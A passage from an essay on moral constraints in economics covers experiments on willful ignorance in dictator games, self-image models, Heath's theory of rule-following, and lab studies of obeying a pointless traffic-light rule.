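In the hidden version, a coin toss decided whether the stranger's payoffs were swapped. If they were, taking the $6 was best for both players. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent chose without clicking. When the players' interests conflicted, only 37 per cent of dictators took the $5.

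People with preferences like Petra's should behave equally well in both versions. If a dictator would give up a dollar to raise a stranger's payment from $1 to $5, she should want to know whether she can. A dictator who doesn't click has no such reason to give up the dollar, because taking the $6 is as likely to help the stranger as to hurt them.

The fall from 74 to 37 per cent is better evidence for Rabin's distinction than the 44 per cent who didn't click, because a completely selfish dictator would have no reason to click either. About a quarter of dictators took the $6 even when they knew what it would do.

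Dictators might also have had more mundane reasons not to click. Clicking takes a little effort and delays getting paid, and people often think leaving something undone is less bad than doing something wrong. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences by giving each dictator two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payoffs and one that didn't. Each dictator had to open one, and the experimenters could not tell what any individual had chosen. Fifty-three per cent chose to remain ignorant. When interests conflicted, 78 per cent of choices were fair in the open version and 22 per cent in the hidden one. The difference was statistically significant, but the experiment had only 54 participants, half of them dictators.

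*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in a much larger sample, which combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variations of this experiment. Forty per cent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people received the information, less than half the drop in the original experiment.

Avoidance also varies widely. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, looked at 14 studies from that meta-analysis that used the original game. The share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the studies and was 45 per cent overall (1,492 of 3,332). In one study, the share fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to see the information, and fell further when they would see it unless they opted out. Some studies, including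 one with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

Neither of Rabin's models explains why the default matters so much when information is free. Some participants may have overlooked the button or not thought about what it was for. But carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because Grossman and Hua report that some people remained ignorant even when this cost them money, and that people readily clicked when ignorance would not have excused a selfish choice. Both findings fit Cora, who has a use for ignorance only when it permits her to do what she wants.

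### Protecting a self-image

Dana, Weber and Kuang drew a different conclusion from their results. They thought that many people share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Someone with this motive might avoid information to satisfy a preference for keeping a good opinion of herself.

Suppose a third shopper, Iris, gets the same 0.4 from grapes and also wants to think of herself as decent. Buying grapes she knew to be harmful would lower her self-respect by 1. Buying without reading the leaflet lowers it by only 0.05, because she can tell herself that the grapes were probably fine. At a q of 0.3, not reading is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 and reading is worth 0.28, so she doesn't read the leaflet, just as Cora doesn't. But Iris has no constraint; she chooses the option with the larger total of pleasure and self-respect.

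If buying the grapes without reading the leaflet lowered her self-respect by more than 0.12, she would read it. This might explain why people avoid information less when they have to actively choose ignorance, since it is harder to think well of oneself after making that choice.

Iris's utility function is ordinary if we include her opinion of herself in the outcome, so avoiding information doesn't prove that a person's morality lies outside her preferences. It does count against the preference economists usually assign to generous people, a concern for how much others receive. Iris cares about the workers only insofar as they affect her opinion of herself. Her function could match Cora's behaviour without including the reason most people would give for boycotting grapes.

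Rabin recognised that his model leaves out self-image and guilt, and some of his remarks suggest how to distinguish these motives from a moral constraint. Someone who passes a homeless person and knows she will soon forget the encounter can refuse to help without much damage to her later opinion of herself. A constraint would still apply, because it concerns what she believes now. Conversely, Cora would buy grapes that are probably harmless, but someone worried about her self-image might refuse them in case she later learns that they did harm and thinks herself selfish.

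Self-image has since become its own field in economics. In *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) review experiments from laboratories, the internet and everyday settings, and list avoiding information as one effect of wanting to protect a valued identity. Vu and colleagues also say their evidence is consistent with people looking for excuses that preserve a good self-image.

The most direct test, however, found that image concerns did lead people to avoid information, but substantially less than one might have expected. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) studied 6,421 participants and added control conditions to the usual experiment that removed the role of image and changed as little else as possible. In an earlier version with 4,626 participants, Exley and Kessler (2021) estimated the effect at less than half of what the usual method would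 suggest.

This weakens the case for Iris but does little to support the case for Cora. Grossman and Hua think inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may account for a sizeable part of the ignorance in these experiments, and an inattentive dictator isn't trying to evade anything.

Self-image can also be modelled as a constraint rather than a preference. In *A model of moral balancing under motivated reasoning*, Flörchinger (2026) assumes that people must maintain a positive self-image, which they do by interpreting their past behaviour favourably. In this model, people tend to behave more selfishly if the constraint applies only in the long run, and this effect is stronger the better they are at flattering themselves.

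### Constraints that people accept

Cora would gladly be rid of her constraint. Rabin describes her real goal as self-interest and suggests that rules like hers may be left over from what parents and society taught us. He contrasts them with concern for one's family, which may be an innate preference. If so, people should be less inclined to avoid bad news about how their conduct affects their children, but he knew of no research on this.

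Many people have a different attitude to their moral constraints. One skipper may obey a fishing quota only because she has to. She wants to get round it, so she is pleased when the harbour scales read low. Another may support the same quota because she wants there to be fish next year, so she wants the scales to be accurate. In Scanlon's theory, the owner of the dye works is like the second skipper. If she wants Viktor to have no good objection to her conduct, she has a reason to test the water, because he could reasonably object if she didn't.

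There is evidence that people divide in this way. In the experiments in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) let over 9,000 participants choose how easy it would be to distort their own beliefs in a self-serving direction. More than 40 per cent preferred to make it easier, even at a cost, and 30 per cent preferred to make it harder. The first group behaved like Cora, and the second seems to have wanted protection from her kind of reasoning. Grossman and Hua mention a rarer group who avoid information about payoffs to stay generous, although this behaviour often disappears after small changes to the experiment.

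Rabin's slogan is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover every moral constraint. People try to get around constraints they would rather not have, but someone who accepts a constraint because of what it protects will usually want to know when it applies.

But accepting a constraint isn't always enough to remove the incentive to avoid information. Ines, in the avalanche case, sincerely accepts hers. With a limit of 5 per cent, she may shoot a skier who has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, and so save ten people. Suppose she could first check, instantly and without effort, whether he is aware of the danger. There is a 4 per cent chance that she would find him innocent and have to let the ten die, so checking lowers the expected number she saves from 10 to 9.6. Her wish to save lives therefore gives her the same kind of reason not to check that Cora's liking for grapes gave Cora.

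The incentive to avoid information arises because the threshold refers to what the agent believes. If Ines's constraint is only that she must not shoot when she believes the risk is above 5 per cent, she complies by not checking. If its point is to protect innocent skiers, she should check, even though ten people may die as a result. Neither a threshold on her beliefs nor a record of whom she shot at each level of risk can express that difference.

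## Heath's rule-follower: norms kept separate from preferences

Someone who checks whether a skier is innocent before she shoots seems to be applying a principle, "do not kill the innocent", rather than a number or a cut-off. Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, tries in *Following the Rules* (2008) to give such principles their own place in the theory of rational choice, beside beliefs and desires. His book is the fullest attempt so far to do this.

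### Beliefs, desires and principles

In Heath's model, as Swindal (2012) describes it in *Norms and Causes*, beliefs concern the state of the world, desires concern outcomes, and rules govern actions. Suppose Alma sells second-hand vans. She believes that a buyer won't notice a worn gearbox, she wants the money, and she accepts the principle that she must not deceive people. In standard decision theory, the principle can affect her choice only by changing how much she wants some outcome, whereas in Heath's theory it applies directly to the act of deceiving.

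Heath thinks decision theory needs this addition because it has problems when people's choices depend on one another. Joseph Mendola describes two of these problems in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One is coordination. If two drivers meet on a narrow lane, each should keep left if the other does and right if the other does, and their desires don't determine which side to choose. The other is co-operation, as when Nadia and Tom both post empty boxes. Heath argues that punishment, altruism, long-range planning and convention don't solve these problems, and that experiments on games support his alternative.

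That alternative is a "normative control system", a general disposition to give reasons from social norms a certain weight against reasons from desires. The same disposition covers morality, etiquette and the rules of good reasoning. Its content depends on the norms a person has learned. If Alma moves to an auction house where everyone expects sellers to keep quiet about faults, she may stop mentioning faulty gearboxes, although she wants money and respects norms as much as before. Heath traces the disposition to human evolution. People tend to copy those around them and to punish those who don't conform, even when they lose something by doing so.

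Heath does not formalize this account, as Swindal notes, so no formula specifies how principles and desires combine. A principle could either outweigh a desire or exclude it from consideration. According to Metapsychology's review of Heath's earlier book, *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, a successful upbringing leads people to give normative reasons *priority* over strategic ones. That resembles Sen's permitted sets, in which a rule removes options before the person consults her tastes. In the later book, as Mendola presents it, principles have a *weight* that can overbalance desires, which sounds more like a term in a sum.

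### Whether the disposition is a preference after all

Mendola calls the normative control system a meta-preference, or higher-order preference. A critic could say that Heath has only moved the preference up a level. If Alma gives norms a weight, an economist could describe her with a utility function of the same form as the one Krupka and Weber use for players in the dictator game. The economist could then estimate the weight from her choices and call it her preference for compliance.

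The best answer available to Heath comes from his treatment of weakness of will. Following George Ainslie's work on hyperbolic discounting, he holds that people who seem to act against their better judgement are really discounting the future very steeply in the short term. Suppose Alma values a sum of money at its amount divided by one plus the number of days she must wait. Then $60 today is worth 60 to her and $100 tomorrow is worth 50, so she takes the $60. When the same payments are ten and eleven days away, they are worth about 5.5 and 8.3, so she plans to wait for the $100. Heath models this kind of discounting as a meta-preference too, but it describes how Alma combines her desires for things at different times, rather than a further desire to have things early. The normative control system could likewise describe how she combines desires and principles.

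This is a good defence if a preference is a desire. It doesn't help if a preference is a total ranking, as Hausman holds, because whatever Alma concludes after considering the principle then counts as her preference. Heath can accept that, but he must deny that the principle influenced her by being something she already wanted. R. Jay Wallace leaves room for the same denial. According to *Normativity and the Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that a person's beliefs, together with principles or norms, may sometimes completely explain why she is moved to act. She does have a desire, but the beliefs and norms explain it too, as with Nagel's motivated desires.

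Heath also redefines desire. Following Robert Brandom, he treats beliefs, desires and accepted principles as commitments in a public practice of giving and asking for reasons. If Alma says she wants to sell the van today, other people can ask her why and point out what else she has said she wants. Her desires are therefore as open to criticism as her principles.

Mendola finds this too demanding, since animals that can't speak seem to have beliefs and desires. He adds that Heath himself thinks the disposition to conform to norms came before language and made it possible. If so, something like accepting a rule must also have come before language, and can't depend on a linguistic practice. This objection does more damage to Heath's account of what it is to accept a principle than to his claim that decision theory needs principles.

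### A rule and a penalty of 100

Suppose Alma treats honesty as a preference, so that her utility is her income in dollars minus 100 for each time she deceives someone. When deceiving would gain her less than $100, she behaves like a dealer who rules out deception on principle. Unlike that dealer, she would hide a fault that lowered the price by $150.

As with Marta's promise, a larger penalty restores agreement only until a bigger gain is available. The penalty must at least match what the agent would gain by breaking the rule, and that gain depends on her situation.

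The same is true in optimisation. In the fishing example, a fine of 4 per tonne kept the skipper to her quota of 3 tonnes, because at that point her marginal profit was also 4. Suppose the price of fish rises, so that her profit is 14x − x² instead of 10x − x². Her marginal profit at 3 tonnes is now 8, and with a fine of 4 she lands 5 tonnes, whereas under the quota she would still stop at 3. Economists call the marginal gain from relaxing a constraint its shadow price. A fine must be at least as high as the shadow price to have the same effect as the constraint, so whoever sets the fine must know the price of fish and raise the fine when that price goes up, while the quota can stay the same.

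Alma would seldom need to revise a penalty larger than any likely gain, but it would make her too cautious in doubtful cases, as very large and infinite penalties did for Ines. A rule against deception also has to cover doubtful cases, but it lets Alma decide how sure she must be that something is deceptive without also deciding how much money would make her deceive.

### What a separate rule adds

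Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, argues that treating a norm as one more item in the utility function misrepresents how it works. The economist Timur Kuran had similarly held that people trade their preferences off against one another, whereas they experience their values as obligatory. But he also thought that people whose values are impossible to satisfy end up trading moral utility against ordinary utility, and Anderson replies that this brings back the single utility function Kuran had rejected.

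She compares reason to a judge who decides which court has jurisdiction, rather than to a pair of scales. A member of Congress can't support a spending bill in debate by saying that it will make her rich. Her wish to be rich has no standing there, however strong it is, though it does when she chooses her own investments. Joseph Raz takes a related view of law. As Hoeft and colleagues (2025) explain, he thinks that without legal norms people may well decide as economists suppose, by weighing all their reasons. A legal norm makes the decision simpler, at least when little is at stake, rather than adding another reason to weigh.

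A rule is also easier for other people to use. If Alma tells her customers that she never deceives anyone, they know what to expect and what to complain about. They learn very little if she says that she deceives people only for more than $100, because they don't know what she stands to gain. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, a 2026 manuscript by Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, suggests that societies adopt categorical rules for a similar reason. People often have legitimate reasons for failing to co-operate, so it can be hard to tell an honest excuse from a dishonest one. A rigid rule reduces this ambiguity but gives up some good outcomes.

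People can also owe it to others to follow a rule. Anderson relies on Margaret Gilbert's theory that a social norm is a principle that members of a group jointly accept, so that each is accountable to the others for keeping it. She discusses Viviana Zelizer's observation that many people consider paying a child for household chores improper, a kind of bribe. In a utility function, the money and the child's sense of belonging to the family would both just raise the value of washing up. But parents who object to paying think the child already owes the family her share of the work.

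People may keep such norms for reasons other than avoiding others' resentment. Robert Sugden says he doesn't take the seat of a train passenger who has gone to the toilet because everyone in the carriage would side with the passenger. Anderson replies that Sugden would side with the passenger too if someone else stole the seat. Whatever makes him disapprove of the thief also gives him a reason not to steal the seat himself, even in an empty carriage.

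Finally, people can criticise the rule itself. A colleague might ask Alma why she is frank with buyers about gearboxes but says nothing when a pensioner offers to sell her a van for half its value. If honesty matters because people rely on what she tells them, perhaps her rule should cover sellers as well. A penalty of 100 can be criticised for little except being too high or too low. A defender of utility functions can correctly answer that the penalty may attach to "breaking a justified rule", so that all this criticism bears on when the penalty applies, but the criticism would still be about the rule.

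### Conflicts and emergencies

A utility function is convenient because it settles every conflict. Suppose a friend sells his van through Alma and makes her promise not to tell anyone that he is bankrupt. A buyer asks her whether the owner is in financial trouble. Saying no would deceive the buyer, saying yes would betray her friend, and if she refused to answer, the buyer would guess the truth. If her utility function assigns a penalty of 100 to deception and 60 to betraying a confidence, she tells the truth, but if she has only two rules without weights, she has no way to decide between them.

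Anderson would ask whether Alma's position as a dealer or as a friend has authority here, but both seem to. Swindal raises the same problem for Heath and Brandom, who he argues don't explain how someone decides when more than one norm applies. He proposes that norms shape a person's intention without determining what she does, and that we can tell which norm she acted on only by looking back at the act. This may describe hard choices accurately, but it doesn't help Alma decide while the buyer is waiting.

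Emergencies cause similar trouble. Suppose a thug asks Alma where one of her customers is, and will break the customer's arm if he finds him. Most people think she should lie, so her rule needs an exception for serious harm and a threshold for how serious the harm must be. A defender of utility functions would naturally reply that a rule with enough exceptions and weights is a utility term. For example, "Do not deceive anyone unless it does more than $100 worth of good" is equivalent to a $100 penalty on deception.

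The reply is right about exceptions that depend only on how much is at stake, but some depend on *what* is at stake. Suppose Alma would lie to save the customer's arm but not to make any amount of money, and would spend at most $500 to save the arm. If her utility is the sum of these ordinary values minus a penalty for lying, the penalty must be less than 500, or she wouldn't lie to save the arm. But a penalty that small wouldn't stop her from lying to make $1,000, so no penalty fits both choices.

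Her choices may not even form a ranking. Suppose her exception applies only when she has no honest way of saving the arm. Given only two options at a time, she lies rather than let the thug break it, lets him break it rather than pay him $1,000 to go away, and pays him rather than lie, because paying is an honest way of saving the arm. These choices form a circle like Maurice's, and no utility function fits them unless we redescribe the outcomes.

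This case exposes a fault in Alma's rule, even though it might seem to support separate rules in general. If Alma can do any of the three, her rule forbids the lie because she could pay the $1,000, and she then decides not to pay. The customer's arm gets broken, whereas the rule would have let her lie to prevent it if she hadn't had the money. A sensible amendment would let her lie when the honest option costs too much, but someone would have to set a number for "too much". So the reply has some force even here. Rules about what kind of reason can justify an exception differ from utility terms, but in practice people who hold them will probably need a few weights as well.

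### Why follow the rules?

If Alma's honesty is a preference, she can easily explain why she should be honest by saying that she wants to be. That gives no reason to be honest to someone who lacks the preference, like Aurelia on the bus. If honesty is a rule, it is less obvious why Alma should follow it when she would rather not.

Heath answers that anyone who can ask this question already follows rules. Asking for reasons and accepting good ones means conforming to norms of reasoning, which takes the same disposition that sustains morality. People therefore cannot step outside all norms to ask whether to have any. They can only criticise some of their rules while relying on others, like the sailors in Otto Neurath's image who rebuild their ship plank by plank at sea. Heath thinks this is true even of utilitarians and contract theorists, who want to reduce morality to a single principle.

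Mendola objects that he has known people who were committed to principles of theoretical reasoning but not to the core of any morality worthy of the name. Heath's argument does seem to prove less than he wants. It gives Alma a reason to think that she can't give up every rule, but she could give up the rule against deception and still reason perfectly well. To defend that rule, she would have to say what is wrong with deceiving people. Scanlon tried to answer a question of that sort, and Heath's appeal to a general disposition to follow rules doesn't replace Scanlon's answer.

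### Obeying a pointless rule

If people have a general disposition to follow norms, some should obey even a rule that benefits no one. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) tested this at Maastricht University. Each participant moved a stick figure across a screen past five red traffic lights, each turning green after five seconds. Participants started with €8 and lost 8 cents for every second they took, so waiting at all five lights cost them €2 of the €6 they could have earned. They could walk through a red light at any time. The instructions included the sentence "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green", but no reason for the rule and no penalty for breaking it.

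Even so, 62.5 per cent of participants waited at every light. When the instructions left out the sentence about the rule and just explained how the lights worked, only 12.5 per cent did. So the lights alone account for some of the waiting, but people waited mostly because they had read that it was the rule.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran a simpler version online as part of a series of experiments with 14,034 participants. A single traffic light turned green after 12 seconds, and participants lost 5 cents out of a dollar each second. Seventy per cent of 4,970 people waited for green. Among another 2,762, who first had to answer questions about what they would earn by obeying and by disobeying, 57.8 per cent waited. The rate was about the same, 59.7 per cent, when a cross above a grey area replaced the traffic light. Carelessness or driving habits may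 therefore explain some of the obedience, but not most of it.

Other people's views and conduct also mattered. Participants said what they would do if various shares of other people followed the rule, or disapproved of breaking it. Between 22 and 23 per cent would obey in every case. Many of the rest would obey only if enough others did. In another experiment, about 77 per cent of people who repeated the task alone obeyed, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw six others all cross on red. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) also found that seeing others break a rule leads to more violations.

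The last experiments added ordinary motives one at a time. Without any of them, 55 per cent of participants obeyed the rule. When crossing on red cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61 per cent obeyed. Adding a 10 per cent chance of losing all their earnings if they crossed on red made almost no difference (62 per cent), while a 90 per cent chance raised the figure to 78 per cent.

### Could it be a taste for obeying?

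Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explain these results without any separate rules. Their utility function resembles Krupka and Weber's and lowers a person's utility for departing from the norm. They expect people to "run the light" if they care little about norms or if waiting is very expensive for them.

Since few people waited when there was no rule, the taste has to be for following the rule, whatever it requires, and so it looks very like Heath's general disposition. There is some evidence that it is general. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped together the participants who had waited longest, without telling them, and had them play ten rounds of a game in which each could contribute money to a common fund. Both these groups and groups of less obedient people began by contributing 58 per cent of their money. By the last round the obedient groups were contributing 64 per cent and the others 29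 per cent. In randomly mixed groups, people who had waited longer did not contribute more, so they don't seem to have been simply more altruistic. They probably contributed provided that others did. The link between waiting and behaviour in dictator games was weaker and only marginally significant.

More than a fifth of people obeyed "unconditionally", which seems to be the result most favourable to keeping rules separate from preferences. Gächter and colleagues treat it as a sign of intrinsic respect for rules, and they mention the idea that a rule can act as a "deontic constraint". But the result shows that these people obeyed whatever others did or thought, not that they would obey at any cost, since waiting cost them about 60 cents. Someone whose preferences counted breaking a rule as a $1 loss would have given the same answers. In the study's general framework, people also weigh respect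 for rules against incentives, expectations and concern for others, so it is closer to Krupka and Weber's model than to Vanberg's rule-follower, who doesn't weigh them.

The experiments may also not concern anything like morality. Lucas Molleman says in University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025) that people act partly from "a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". Since nobody gave the participants a reason for waiting, any such belief must have rested on who had made the rule. They may have obeyed to please the experimenter. Both research teams accept this description but reply that all rules make demands. That reply is fair if the subject is obedience, but a person with a moral constraint usually has some idea of what it is for. Gächter and colleagues themselves point out that people have also obeyed orders to commit atrocities.

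To test whether people wait because of a preference or because they treat the rule as a constraint, experimenters would have to raise the cost of waiting, say from 60 cents to $60. Even then, anyone who still waited might just attach a very large penalty to breaking the rule. Experimenters could also let participants choose beforehand between a version with the rule and one without it. Someone who enjoys obeying would choose the version with the rule and give up money to follow it. Someone who only dislikes breaking rules would choose the version without it and walk straight through the lights, and so would someone who never breaks a rule but doesn't want more of them.
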